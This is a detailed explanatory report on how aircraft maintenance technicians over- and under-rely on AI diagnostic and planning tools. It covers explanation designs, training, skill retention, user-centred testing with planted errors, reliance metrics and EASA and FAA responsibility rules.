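An explanation gives people reasons they can compare with what they know. Feature-importance explanations list the readings that most influenced the recommendation. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed the software's answer, such as "if the valve had closed in under two seconds, there would be no alert". Contrastive explanations show why the software chose one cause over another.

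The experiments closest to aircraft maintenance used a machine learning aid for hydraulic systems. Gentile, in *Publications*, summarises two of them, each with 24 people. In one, "normative" explanations (usually comparisons of a case with typical ones) reduced decision time and workload. Adding contrastive explanations also helped people tell the aid's correct estimates from its incorrect ones. In the other, counterfactual explanations reduced false alarms, but Gentile calls the improvements minor and advises caution about possible time savings. The summary gives no effect sizes and does not identify the participants as technicians.

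In a study of therapists and laypeople that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes, counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong AI outputs by 21% compared with feature importance. The therapists over-relied less than the laypeople. But with either kind of explanation, people who saw a wrong output still did worse than people working without the AI.

Explanations can also make people accept more wrong advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) studied a task for drone security operators, who check whether a cyberattack alert is right. The 57 participants needed experience with AI but did not have to be working operators. Each judged 20 alerts before and after using the tool, and the AI was right about 14 of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict. The second also had a dashboard of charts,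 and the third could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence. The researchers included confident errors and hesitant correct answers so that participants could not rely on the AI's confidence.

| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and their own was wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
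| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but the chatbot group did only slightly better than the 70% they would have scored by accepting every AI verdict. People improved mainly by agreeing more often with an AI that was better at the task than they were. When the AI was wrong, people using the chatbot abandoned about 90% of their correct first answers. Nguyen and colleagues compared all three groups in a single statistical test, so they established that the groups differed, but not that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard.

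In other studies, explanations changed very little. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) evaluated a tool for nurse scheduling, a job much like maintenance planning. Users valued the explanations and spent more time looking at the part of the screen that showed them, but they accepted about as many recommendations as they did without them and were no more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations also made no difference to people's confidence or stated reliance.

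The results may differ so much partly because some explanations are harder to check than others. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments had often used tasks that were either very easy or very hard. In an easy task, such as judging whether a film review was favourable, people could decide just as easily without reading an explanation. In hard tasks, the explanation was often as difficult to follow as the task itself. Explanations should help most when checking one takes much less work than doing the task.

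Checking a recommendation is worthwhile if it saves a technician more time on average than it takes. Suppose 10% of recommendations to replace a valve are wrong, and each needless replacement wastes four hours. A check that always exposes the error would save an average of 24 minutes per recommendation (10% of 240 minutes). A five-minute check is worthwhile, but a 40-minute one is not, unless a wrong replacement also affects safety or leaves a dangerous fault on the aircraft. A graph showing that the valve's readings jumped on the day someone changed its sensor takes seconds to check. A list of 30 readings and their weights would take much longer, and most technicians would have to take it on trust.

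A fluent written explanation may be the worst of these aids because reading it feels like checking the recommendation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. It proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, because the greater risk then is rejecting good advice. A maintenance tool could do this by showing the explanation when the technician presses "reject".

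Pointing to evidence that people can see for themselves also helps. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations citing specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. For a valve, "it closed in 3.1 seconds on Tuesday, instead of its usual 1.8" is better than "its behaviour was abnormal".

The AI can also argue both for and against its own output. Microsoft's *Contrastive explanations* illustrates this with a true claim, but the AI's argument against it contains factual errors. A technician who read a persuasive but false objection to every recommendation might start rejecting good ones. Microsoft warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises testing them with the system's actual users.

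Asking users which explanation they prefer can help a designer choose what to try, but it cannot replace such a test because it does not show which tool leads to better decisions. The therapists and laypeople found feature importance more useful than counterfactual explanations, although it led to more over-reliance. Nguyen's participants also rated the chatbot's explanations slightly higher than the dashboard's (4.10 against 3.90). *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems* (Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues, 2025) asked people about tools that predict machine failures. Participants ranked performance above transparency, and both novices and experts strongly preferred visual explanations to ones about the model's structure.

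### Committing to a judgment first

Having people make their own judgment before they see the software's can work for other recommendations as well as for image inspection. In troubleshooting, the technician enters a suspected cause before the software displays its own. If the two differ, the technician knows that something needs checking.

Zhang and colleagues report that earlier experiments reduced over-reliance by having users make a first judgment before seeing the recommendation, or by making them wait for it. Users disliked both methods and got no help from the software while forming their first judgment.

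Committing to an answer first can also lead people to defend a wrong one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a problem and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. The least confident adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, and the most confident 35.9%. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the study, so it needs further testing. Relying less on the AI when confident is sensible if confident people are usually right, but a technician who is sure that the valve is stuck, because the last three were, may reject a correct recommendation to test the sensor.

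### Giving evidence without a recommendation

Software can also collect and highlight evidence but leave the choice to the user. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that directs pathologists to the parts of an image most likely to contain a tumour, without showing the model's verdict. Its designers set it to miss as little as possible, so pathologists who found nothing in those areas could be fairly sure that the rest was clear. Borescope software could work similarly. In another design, software for diagnosing sepsis suggests laboratory tests that would reduce the doctor's uncertainty. A troubleshooting assistant could likewise suggest the test that best separates a stuck valve from a faulty position sensor, without naming either as the cause.

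To compare evidence with recommendations, Zhang and colleagues asked 32 professional pilots from German airlines to handle three diversions in a desktop simulator. A diversion is a flight that cannot reach its planned destination, so the pilots must choose another airport. Eight pilots used each version of a planning tool:

- The basic version displayed a table of nearby airports, with their weather and runways and the fuel that would be left on arrival.
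- The recommendation version also recommended up to three airports when an emergency began.
- The evidence version never recommended an airport. It highlighted possible problems in yellow and red, and pilots could use it during normal flight, before anything went wrong.
- The combined version gave highlights in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

On the third flight, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative, but other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and the tool had no traffic data. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool used only the data in the table. They counted a pilot as over-reliant if the pilot chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

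| Version | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|
| Basic | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Evidence | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations clearly led to more over-reliance than the basic table did, even though the pilots were professionals under no time pressure. It is much less clear that the evidence version was better than recommendations. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 6 to 4 in this direction about 30% of the time. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) later wrote in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* that the evidence version led to less over-reliance, but eight pilots in each group are too few to show that.

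The evidence version also influenced pilots. It marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots considered these runways safe but found the red hard to ignore. Seven of the eight pilots with the basic table chose Berlin, compared with four of the eight who saw the highlights. A maintenance screen that shows one sensor reading in red would similarly push the technician towards one cause. Designers should therefore choose the limits at which a reading turns red as carefully as they choose a recommendation.

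Three pilots with the recommendation version ignored its suggestions at first and worked out their own options. Two of those three thought of the traffic, and none of the other five pilots did. This is consistent with the argument for forming a judgment before considering a recommendation, although the pilots who chose to do so may have been more careful anyway.

After an engine failure on the first flight, pilots who saw evidence decided faster than those with the basic table, by 99 seconds with the evidence version and 119 seconds with the combined version. When a passenger had a heart attack on the second flight, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though that difference could be due to chance. Pilots with the combined version had often already picked an airport for an urgent landing, so the recommendation confirmed their plan,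 whereas those who saw only the recommendation had to check it from scratch.

Technicians could get a similar benefit from data that arrives before the aircraft does. While the aircraft is still in the air, a technician could look at the valve's trend and the aircraft's recent repairs and form a suspicion, then see the software's diagnosis at the gate.

In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said that the tool's greatest value was bringing so much information together. Seventeen wanted to know what the figures included, such as whether the flying time covered the approach to the airport. Only three asked why the tool recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted its criteria. Technicians may also want to know what a diagnosis includes, such as whether it takes account of a sensor replaced last night. A short list of what the software did not consider could answer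 many of these questions.

### What it costs to write a plan first

In a follow-up study, *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to choose investment funds for a fictional investor. Each person used two language-model assistants. One recommended funds directly, and the other had them first write their own plan with reasons, then inserted comments on it.

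| | Recommendations | Comments on own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Mental workload score | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Confident in their decisions | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 43% | 67% |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 people | 10 people |

Writing the plan took 8.4 minutes, almost all of the extra time. Comments on people's own plans led to a slightly better spread of investments across countries but a slightly worse one across industries. The study included no significance tests, so these small differences may be due to chance.

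Participants found the comments most helpful while they were still making up their minds. Those who had already worked out a detailed plan tended to keep it, and one admitted looking for sentences that confirmed it. A technician should therefore record a first suspicion before building a case for it.

Nine extra minutes matter a great deal when an aircraft leaves in 40 minutes, but little during a two-week overhaul. Maintenance also requires much less writing than an investment plan. A technician could choose a suspected cause from a list and tap the reading that supports it in perhaps 20 seconds. Planners could similarly mark the two aircraft they consider most urgent before the software displays its schedule.

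Nobody knows how long the benefit would last. Zhang and Reicherts report that over-reliance on an AI that gave recommendations grew with repeated use, even when each use was brief and spread over a longer period. People also over-relied much more when decisions were difficult than when they were easy. In a doctoral thesis, Zhang explains that these experiments used simple tasks and lay users, so the effect in technicians could be smaller. Still, after a few months of agreeing with the software, a technician might start entering whatever cause it usually names. An airline could check for this by tracking whether first judgments become faster and less varied over time.

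### Training people with the software's failures

The pilots knew that the tool ignored traffic, but most of those who saw its recommendation still overlooked the traffic. Warning people in training that a tool can fail has the same weakness. NLR describes an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) with a computer aid that could give wrong advice. One group experienced the aid's failures during training, and the other was only told that it might fail. The group that was only told checked the aid's advice considerably less carefully before following it.

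Experiencing failures reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. NLR gives no figures for the size of the effect, and the participants were not aircraft technicians. Manzey later co-wrote the review that concluded training cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible, since people can check more often and still sometimes follow the aid when the evidence contradicts it.

Trainees are unlikely to see enough failures unless instructors plan them. If an aid is right 95% of the time, a trainee who works through 20 ordinary cases has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing it fail. Putting four failures into those 20 cases ensures that the trainee sees some, but it makes the aid look much less reliable than it is. NLR cites research suggesting that even rare failures can damage trust for a long time.

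*To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants debugged an AI system. The researchers hoped this would help participants judge when to rely on the system, but the results did not support that. The researchers warn that showing people a system's weaknesses can lead them to rely on it too little.

Feedback may keep people from disregarding an automated aid. NLR describes an experiment by Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce (2000) in which people looked for a camouflaged soldier with the help of such an aid. Telling them how reliable the aid was and how well they were doing themselves made them less inclined to disregard it. An instructor who plants four failures in a training session could likewise end it by telling each trainee the aid's true error rate and their own.

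NLR recommends training with situations in which the automation has no answer because several faults occur together, since these are more common than outright malfunctions and undermine trust less. Maintenance instructors in its workshops suggested exercises based on pilots' actual fault reports, in which trainees use the manuals to isolate the cause. Airlines could also collect cases in which their own software was wrong, since a technician is more likely to remember a wrong diagnosis on a familiar aircraft than a general warning about AI.

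### Keeping troubleshooting skill

People are more likely to recognise a wrong diagnosis if they can still diagnose faults themselves. NLR cites research in which people who did a task better without automation also found it easier to identify and correct the automation's failures. This does not prove that practising without automation helped them, because more able people may be better at both.

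A 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, summarised by NLR, found that when people stop using their skills, they lose complex mental ones more readily than complex physical ones. A technician who has followed software diagnoses for a year may therefore still fit a valve well but take longer to work out whether the valve is at fault. Supervisors can easily overlook this loss because they can see a badly fitted valve, but they can't see that a technician would struggle with a diagnosis the software has already made.

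Refresher training can slow this loss and sometimes prevent it. Kluge and Frank (2014) compared four kinds of refresher for a simulated process control task. NLR reports these results:

| Refresher | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Repeated the task a few times with supporting information | Preserved skill with a lower mental workload |
| Demonstration | Had one chance to do the task correctly with supporting information | Preserved skill about as well, with a higher workload |
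| Recall | Wrote down the steps from memory | Slightly better than rehearsal for remembering the procedure |
| Rehearsal | Put given steps in order, filled in gaps and found errors | Helped people remember the procedure |

Any refresher was better than none. Real practice was more effective than mental rehearsal, but rehearsal is cheaper, so NLR suggests combining them. However, the task had a known procedure, and technicians most need their diagnostic skill when the procedure gives no further guidance. NLR therefore wants refresher training to include unfamiliar faults, sometimes without the complete troubleshooting manual.

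Technicians can practice judging the software's recommendations without an expensive simulator. According to NLR, a simulation for this purpose needs the correct system logic, inputs and outputs, but does not have to look like the aircraft. Discussing a paper case with colleagues can also help. For example, a small group could spend half an hour working through a flap fault that the software recently misdiagnosed.

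Explanations can also help people make better decisions on their own. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make. In an experiment with 628 people, these improved participants' own decisions more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice. For a technician, such an explanation might read: "This looks like a stuck valve, but the position signal changed before the valve received a command, which points to the sensor." The technician could look for the same clue in later faults, even without the software.

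An airline could build practice into ordinary work by hiding the software's diagnosis for one in ten non-urgent faults until the technician has recorded a cause. A technician who handles 100 such faults a year would get ten practice cases, which would add two and a half hours of work a year if each took an extra 15 minutes. If someone later established the true cause of each fault, the airline would also learn, over many technicians, how often people and software are right about the same faults. It could not learn this without the hidden cases, because a technician who has already seen the software's diagnosis is no longer giving an independent one.

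## Designing and testing the software with its users

To find out whether its own technicians will notice a maintenance tool's mistakes, an airline has to involve them from the start and test the design in stages, each closer to real work. Published experiments can provide ideas for the tool, but they cannot replace these steps.

The general standard is ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed as current in 2025. It covers the whole life of an interactive computer system and describes four activities: understand the context of use, specify what users need, produce a design, and evaluate the design against those needs.

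The FAA's research programme on maintenance, which began in 1989, followed a similar order. Its second progress report, *Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (1993), describes the move from defining problems to building prototypes. It also describes plans for a human factors guide. The researchers asked the guide's future readers what topics, length and format they wanted. The third report, also titled *Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (1993), covers tests with airlines.

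Software that makes recommendations also needs tests of what people do when it is wrong. A full process could have nine steps.

| Step | What it produces |
|---|---|
| Observe the work | A description of who does the job, where and with what |
| Analyse the task | A list of steps, with the information each one needs and the likely errors |
| Divide the work | A list of what the software does and what people do |
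| Build prototypes | Sketches and mock-ups for technicians to criticise |
| Test usability | A list of problems, with the most harmful first |
| Simulate work with planted errors | Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance |
| Record recommendations without using them | The software's false alarm rate on the airline's own aircraft |
| Release to a few users | A decision to extend, change or stop |
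| Monitor | Regular figures, and a new test after each major update |

A hypothetical airline wants a screen for reviewing valve alerts. The first draft lists the alerts by score. An "accept" button orders a replacement valve, and a "reject" button deletes the alert.

### Observing and analysing the work

Designers can start with the written procedures, but those show only how the job is supposed to be done. *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (2021), a study of a Canadian engine repair shop, calls this "work as imagined". The shop's documents gave the steps, tolerances, magnification and lighting for each inspection.

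Actual maintenance work can differ a good deal from what a designer would infer from signed paperwork. The FAA's researchers visited airline inspection sites to redesign workcards, the documents that list the tasks in an inspection. One routine check had 201 items to sign off. In a survey, half of the inspectors said they signed only at the end of the inspection, and 65% did not follow the card's order. The card was heavy and unwieldy, and inspectors often worked outdoors in bad weather and poor light, so they inspected the outside of the aircraft from memory.

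At the invented airline, observers spend several nights with the technicians. They notice that technicians often begin reviews just before a shift change, and that whoever takes over cannot see the previous technician's reasoning. The designers add an "unfinished" status, with a note that the next technician has to open.

A task analysis then breaks the job into steps. For each step, it lists what information people need and what could go wrong. The FAA researchers did this for aircraft inspection, even listing the possible errors in calibrating test equipment. Part of the analysis for the alert screen might look like this.

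| Step | Information needed | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Find the valve | Aircraft registration, left or right side | Looks at the valve on the other side |
| Judge the trend | Recent readings, recent work on the valve and its sensor | Mistakes a change of sensor for a fault |
| Choose an action | Time before departure, available tests and parts | Orders a valve when a test would do |
| Record the result | What the technician found | Writes only "replaced" |

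The airline keeps its repair history in another program, so a technician in a hurry would judge the trend in the readings without checking it. The designers therefore mark recent repairs on the graph.

### Dividing the work between people and software

A computer should compare readings with limits, although the technicians who looked at G-WNSR's bearing data had to do it by eye. A technician may know things that are not in the data, such as that a valve was stiff when a colleague fitted it last week.

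Designers can reasonably start by giving each task to the person or the software, whichever does it better, but the tasks left for the person also have to make sense as a job. In the first draft, the software chooses the action and the technician can only agree or disagree. The designers change the "accept" button so that it orders a quick test of the valve. A technician can order a replacement only after recording that the valve failed the test. The test adds a step to every justified removal but prevents needless ones.

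### Prototypes and usability tests

Technicians can criticise paper sketches before anyone has written much software, and designers can check the sketches against existing guidance. The FAA report has 49 guidelines for workcards, and many apply equally to screens. An instruction should separate the command from the objects and from what to look for, as in "Check: hydraulic lines, control cables, pulleys, for wear, fraying and corrosion". Each step should contain no more than two or three related actions.

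Another guideline is to use different drawings for the left and right sides. The old workcards used the same drawings for both wings, so inspectors had to reverse them mentally. The sketch of the alert screen also has one drawing for both engines, and a technician who tries it points to the wrong valve, so the designers draw each side separately.

In a usability test, technicians try to complete realistic tasks without help while observers note where they go wrong. The test should use the airline's own equipment. The FAA programme learned this from a computer tutor that taught technicians to troubleshoot the Boeing 767's environmental control system, which regulates cabin air. The developers had already run several informal usability studies, but some problems appeared only in an airline's classroom. The developers' computers were two to three times as fast as the airline's, so users in class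 repeated an action when nothing seemed to happen, and the tutor applied the extra input to the next screen. The "back" button only switched between the last two screens, which confused people in class although it had not bothered anyone in earlier tests.

The alert screen has a similar fault on the airline's older tablets. When a technician taps "accept" twice, the second tap accepts the next alert on the list. The designers disable the button until the next alert has loaded and add a way to undo a decision.

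### Simulating work with planted errors

Technicians may find a screen easy to use and still follow its wrong recommendations. To measure this, the airline can give them a set of past alerts and plant errors in some of the recommendations. The errors should resemble those the software makes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments that planted false AI answers and one that used errors the AI had made by itself. Real errors are more convincing, but there may not be enough of each kind for a test.

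The designers could test the alert screen with a reading from a faulty sensor, a missing repair record and a failing valve that triggers no alert. An assistant that answers questions from the maintenance manual needs different test cases. The plausible but wrong instructions for removing a Cessna 172's antenna would make a good one, because only someone who opened the correct page of the manual would notice that the first step was missing. Experts also have to check the answer key. Ha and colleagues found several typographical errors in the questions and answers that a language model had written for their evaluation.

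Telling technicians the right answer after every case would make the test too easy, because they seldom get such feedback at work. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received this feedback learned within a few rounds to match their reliance to the AI's accuracy. According to the paper, such prompt and clear feedback may be rare outside the laboratory, and the second experiment left it out.

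An airline should also test the tool with the technicians who will use it, including new technicians and those on night shifts, because other participants may rely on it differently. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment on tutoring decisions in which online crowd workers over-relied on AI more than professional tutors did on average, although the groups did not differ significantly with one kind of explanation.

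The same experiment had a control group that saw no AI suggestions. On questions where the AI was wrong, this group made significantly fewer wrong decisions than people who saw the suggestions. Without such a group, an airline cannot tell which mistakes the software caused and which the technicians would have made anyway.

### Measuring reliance

Suppose technicians review 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right.

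| | Recommendation is right | Recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Technician accepts | 81 | 6 |
| Technician rejects | 9 | 4 |

The technicians agree with the software in 87 of 100 cases. They accept 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and reject 9 of the 90 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%. An airline that records only agreement cannot distinguish them from technicians who accept 87 right recommendations and no wrong ones, because both groups have an agreement rate of 87%.

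A more informative test asks technicians for their own diagnosis before they see the software's. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) uses two measures from Schemmer and colleagues (2023):

relative AI reliance = wrong first judgments corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first judgments that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first judgments kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first judgments that met wrong advice

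The paper applied these measures to language models that received advice from a specialist diagnostic program about faults in an industrial process. The models failed to use 140 of 295 possible corrections, so their relative AI reliance was 52.5%. They abandoned only 15 of 99 correct judgments, so their relative self-reliance was 84.8%. These figures don't measure how people behave, but they show why a test needs both measures, since a test for over-reliance alone would have missed the models' main weakness, under-reliance.

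The airline should also record whether technicians looked at the evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes. A technician who rejects a wrong recommendation without opening the graph may just distrust the software, and might reject a correct one next time.

In the invented test, five of the six wrong recommendations that technicians accept involve a recently replaced sensor. The graph marks these replacements, but the marks are too small to notice on a tablet. The designers add a line of text directly above the "accept" button: "Sensor replaced yesterday. Earlier readings may not be comparable." They then repeat the test with new cases, since the technicians might remember the old ones.

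### How little a small test can rule out

Ten wrong recommendations are too few to estimate over-reliance precisely. If technicians accept six of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

A perfect result can mislead even more. Suppose technicians catch the planted error in 60 independent trials out of 60. If they really missed 5% of such errors, they would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.95⁶⁰). In general, the highest failure rate *p* that *n* perfect trials leave open at 95% confidence is the one for which:

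(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sixty trials are also hard to make independent. If ten technicians each review six cases, each technician's habits affect six results. In the extreme case, where each technician gets all six right or all six wrong, the test gives only as much information as ten independent trials.

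Small tests are better at finding common problems with a screen than rare ones. Eight testers have an 83% chance of revealing a fault that affects one technician in five, but only a 15% chance of revealing one that affects one in fifty.

Some published evaluations of maintenance software are very small. *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026) describes an assistant for a Lycoming piston engine that finds a procedure and lists the tools for it. Ha and Islam tested it on eight questions, without users, and it gave a complete list of tools for six of them. Even if the eight questions were a random sample, the true success rate could be from about 35% to 97%. On one question, the tool list was right although the assistant had not found the whole procedure. A technician with all the right tools might well assume that the instructions were complete too.

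### Recording recommendations without using them

Next, the airline can run the software on live data while technicians work as before, without seeing its output. This is the first chance to see how the software handles late records, missing flights and the airline's own aircraft.

At the invented airline, a third of the alerts turn out to be about valves that technicians have already replaced, because repair records take two days to reach the software. The designers label each alert with the date of the latest repair record, so that technicians know when to check the aircraft's logbook first.

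A short trial measures false alarms much better than misses. Suppose the trial covers 500 valves for four weeks, which gives 2,000 component-weeks. With the figures from the earlier valve example, the airline would expect about 20 false alarms but only two failures, which is too few to estimate recall. It may also be unclear which alerts are correct, since technicians do not open a panel for an alert they cannot see. Engineers could arrange inspections of a sample of valves with alerts and a few without.

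Hiding the software's recommendations during a trial could be dangerous if the software detects a serious fault. An engineer outside the trial should therefore read and act on alerts about any part whose failure could endanger a flight.

### Limited release and monitoring

The airline can then release the screen to one maintenance station for one kind of alert, while keeping its existing checks. Before the release, it should write down what would make it withdraw the screen, such as a technician dismissing a failure because of the screen.

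Software that works well at one station may not work as well at another. Dela Peña, Clariza and Aballiar-Vista (2026) evaluated software for sorting faults in line maintenance, the work that technicians do between flights. For each fault, the software gave a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time, and it did so 91.9% of the time. But its performance tended to decline on data from other stations.

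Staff and equipment also differ between stations. At the invented airline's second station, nobody on the night shift has the equipment for the valve test, so technicians accept the alert and then cannot do the work. The designers change the screen to show only the actions possible at that station. If there are none, it shows the phone number for maintenance control.

For as long as the airline uses the software, it needs to keep tracking the acceptance rate for each kind of alert, the technicians' findings, the failures that occurred without an alert, and the time people spend on each review. A sudden change in any of these can be the first sign of a problem.

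After an update from the supplier, technicians at the invented airline begin rejecting far more alerts about one valve. The screen still shows the old version's accuracy. The designers reset the accuracy figures after each update and make technicians acknowledge a notice of what changed. Technicians might miss a less prominent notice, because in the FAA survey 88% of inspectors on a heavier check had at some time missed a workcard revision. The airline also repeats the planted-error test for that alert.

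Incident report forms should also include a question about the software. According to Key and colleagues, about 80% of maintenance investigations use Boeing's Maintenance Error Decision Aid, which focuses much more on what happened and its consequences than on contributing factors. They give the example of a 2011 helicopter crash near Las Vegas that killed five people. A technician had reused a nut against the guidance and had not properly installed a safety pin, and a later inspection missed the errors. The accident database recorded a "maintenance failure", although the investigation also cited fatigue, work schedules and a lack of detail in the technical documents. If the technician had followed an AI recommendation, that label would not show it either. Investigators should save what was on the screen at the time of the work, since the supplier may have changed the software before they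 examine it.

### What evaluations of maintenance aids have measured

The FAA tested its computer tutor in 1992 with 10 airline instructors and 10 technicians. Half used it alone, and an instructor taught the others with it. After two and a half hours, everyone took a troubleshooting exam.

| | Used the tutor alone | Instructor taught with the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about components | 46.7% | 80.0% |
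| Questions about troubleshooting | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Overall score | 65.1% | 70.3% |

Only the difference on components was statistically significant. Satisfaction was high and almost identical in the two groups, so measuring it did not reveal that one group had learned much less about the components. The test also could not show whether the tutor improved troubleshooting, because both groups used the tutor and neither took an exam beforehand. The FAA acknowledged that there were too few participants, that most were already good at troubleshooting, and that an exam may not predict performance on the job. It would have preferred experts to judge the participants' work on real equipment.

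The workcard project tested its design on real inspections. Eight inspectors each inspected one wing with the old card and the other with the new one, then rated both cards. Half started with the new card, so practice should not have favoured either. The new card scored significantly better on 13 of 14 points, including readability, ease of understanding and the chance of missing information. The exception was the amount of information on the card.

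The FAA concluded that this result proved its method valid. The result is good evidence that inspectors preferred the new card, and the old one had obvious faults that could lead to errors. But the researchers did not count how many defects inspectors found with each card. Inspectors might also rate a card highly because it leaves out a tedious but important check.

Recent claims often concern time rather than errors. webAI reports that its manual assistant cut search time by 98%, but that figure came from one engine change at an unnamed European regional operator, according to Maintworld. The time saved could make maintenance safer if technicians used it to read the procedure and check their work. If managers shorten the job by the same amount, technicians will have no more time to catch mistakes than before. To assess safety, an airline should compare errors, such as missed warnings, wrong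 parts and work that technicians had to repeat.

Even a test that counts errors can miss important ones. Participants in a simulation know they are being watched and may expect tricks, especially if one recommendation in ten is wrong. They usually start each case fresh and finish it without interruption, but G-WNSR's technician did hours of other work between doubting the graph and signing the release.

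An airline can make the simulation more realistic by interrupting technicians, giving them other jobs and having them hand over half-finished cases. It can also make the planted errors rarer. If 20 technicians each review 100 alerts over several weeks, and only one of each technician's alerts is wrong, the airline can see how 20 people respond to an error after they have had time to get used to the software being right. The alerts should come from records of past flights, so that nobody can act on a planted error on an aircraft that is about to fly.

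## Who is responsible and what regulators require

A person still signs the release to service, however carefully an airline tests its software. Whether that signature protects against bad advice from the software depends on what the technician signs for and what they can check.

### What the signature certifies

In the European Union, a maintenance organisation authorises certain technicians to sign on its behalf. The signature certifies that the organisation has properly done the work ordered, using current approved data, and that it knows of no non-compliance that would endanger the flight.

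In the United States, a technician's signature approves the aircraft for return to service only for the work performed. An airline's release also certifies that the work followed the airline's manual, that authorised people made the required inspections, and that no known condition makes the aircraft unairworthy. A licensed technician must understand the manufacturer's current instructions for a task before using the licence for it, so reading an AI assistant's summary is not enough.

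The maintenance organisation is responsible for the conditions in which maintenance is done. It must provide tools, approved data and enough qualified staff, and EU rules require it to consider the limits of human performance when it plans tasks and shifts. The airline is responsible for having the right maintenance done on time. Under US rules, it keeps primary responsibility for airworthiness even when it hires a repair station to do the work.

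A release can therefore be truthful even though the software's error remains uncorrected on the aircraft. If prediction software flags a sound valve as faulty, the technician can replace it exactly as the manual requires and honestly sign for the work.

| The software's error | What the technician signs for | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant omits a step | The manual's procedure, including that step | The technician, by opening the manual |
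| A prediction blames the wrong valve | The replacement of that valve | The technician, by testing the valve first |
| A prediction misses a failing valve | Nothing, because nobody ordered any work | Whoever does the next scheduled check |
| Planning software omits an inspection | Only the work that the planner ordered | The airline, by auditing its due dates |

### Does a signature make AI advice safe?

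A technician who has to sign for the work has a strong reason to check the advice, and may have information about the aircraft that the software lacks. Naming a responsible person also makes it harder for an organisation to blame the computer. This argument works well for the first two errors in the table, because the technician can open the manual or test a valve in minutes.

The objection is that signing makes people take the blame for work they have no means to check. Suppose software selects 20 of 300 blade photographs for review, and the technician has 20 minutes. Looking at all 300 would take 75 minutes at 15 seconds each, the average pace in the 2022 comparison of people and machines, so the technician can vouch only for the 20 selected. The technician who released G-WNSR had opened the right graph but could not make it show the reading that mattered.

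The European regulator, EASA, accepts part of this objection. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It also proposed a more useful test for tools that approved organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for purpose. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

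By this criterion, a valve alert needs little qualification if a technician always tests the valve before replacing it. But that test verifies only the alerts. If the airline cancels a scheduled inspection because the software is monitoring the valve, it is relying on the software to catch every fault, and nobody checks the valve when there is no alert. Nobody checks the 280 unopened photographs either. In both cases the airline needs evidence about what the software misses, which a signature cannot provide.

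### EASA's levels of AI

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 sorts AI tools by how much they decide. Level 1 is assistance, Level 2 is human-AI teaming, and Level 3 is advanced automation. The paper builds on the four stages of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described in 2000. The maintenance examples below are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | User's authority | Example |
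|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Shows that a valve is closing more slowly |
| 1B | Helps the user make a decision | Full | Recommends testing the valve tonight |
| 2A | Decides and acts, but the user can check and stop everything | Full | Orders the test unless a planner cancels it |
| 2B | Takes some decisions with relative independence under supervision | Partial | Moves jobs between nights while a planner watches |
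| 3A | Decides and acts, and the user can override it when alerted | Limited | Runs the schedule and calls a planner about problems |
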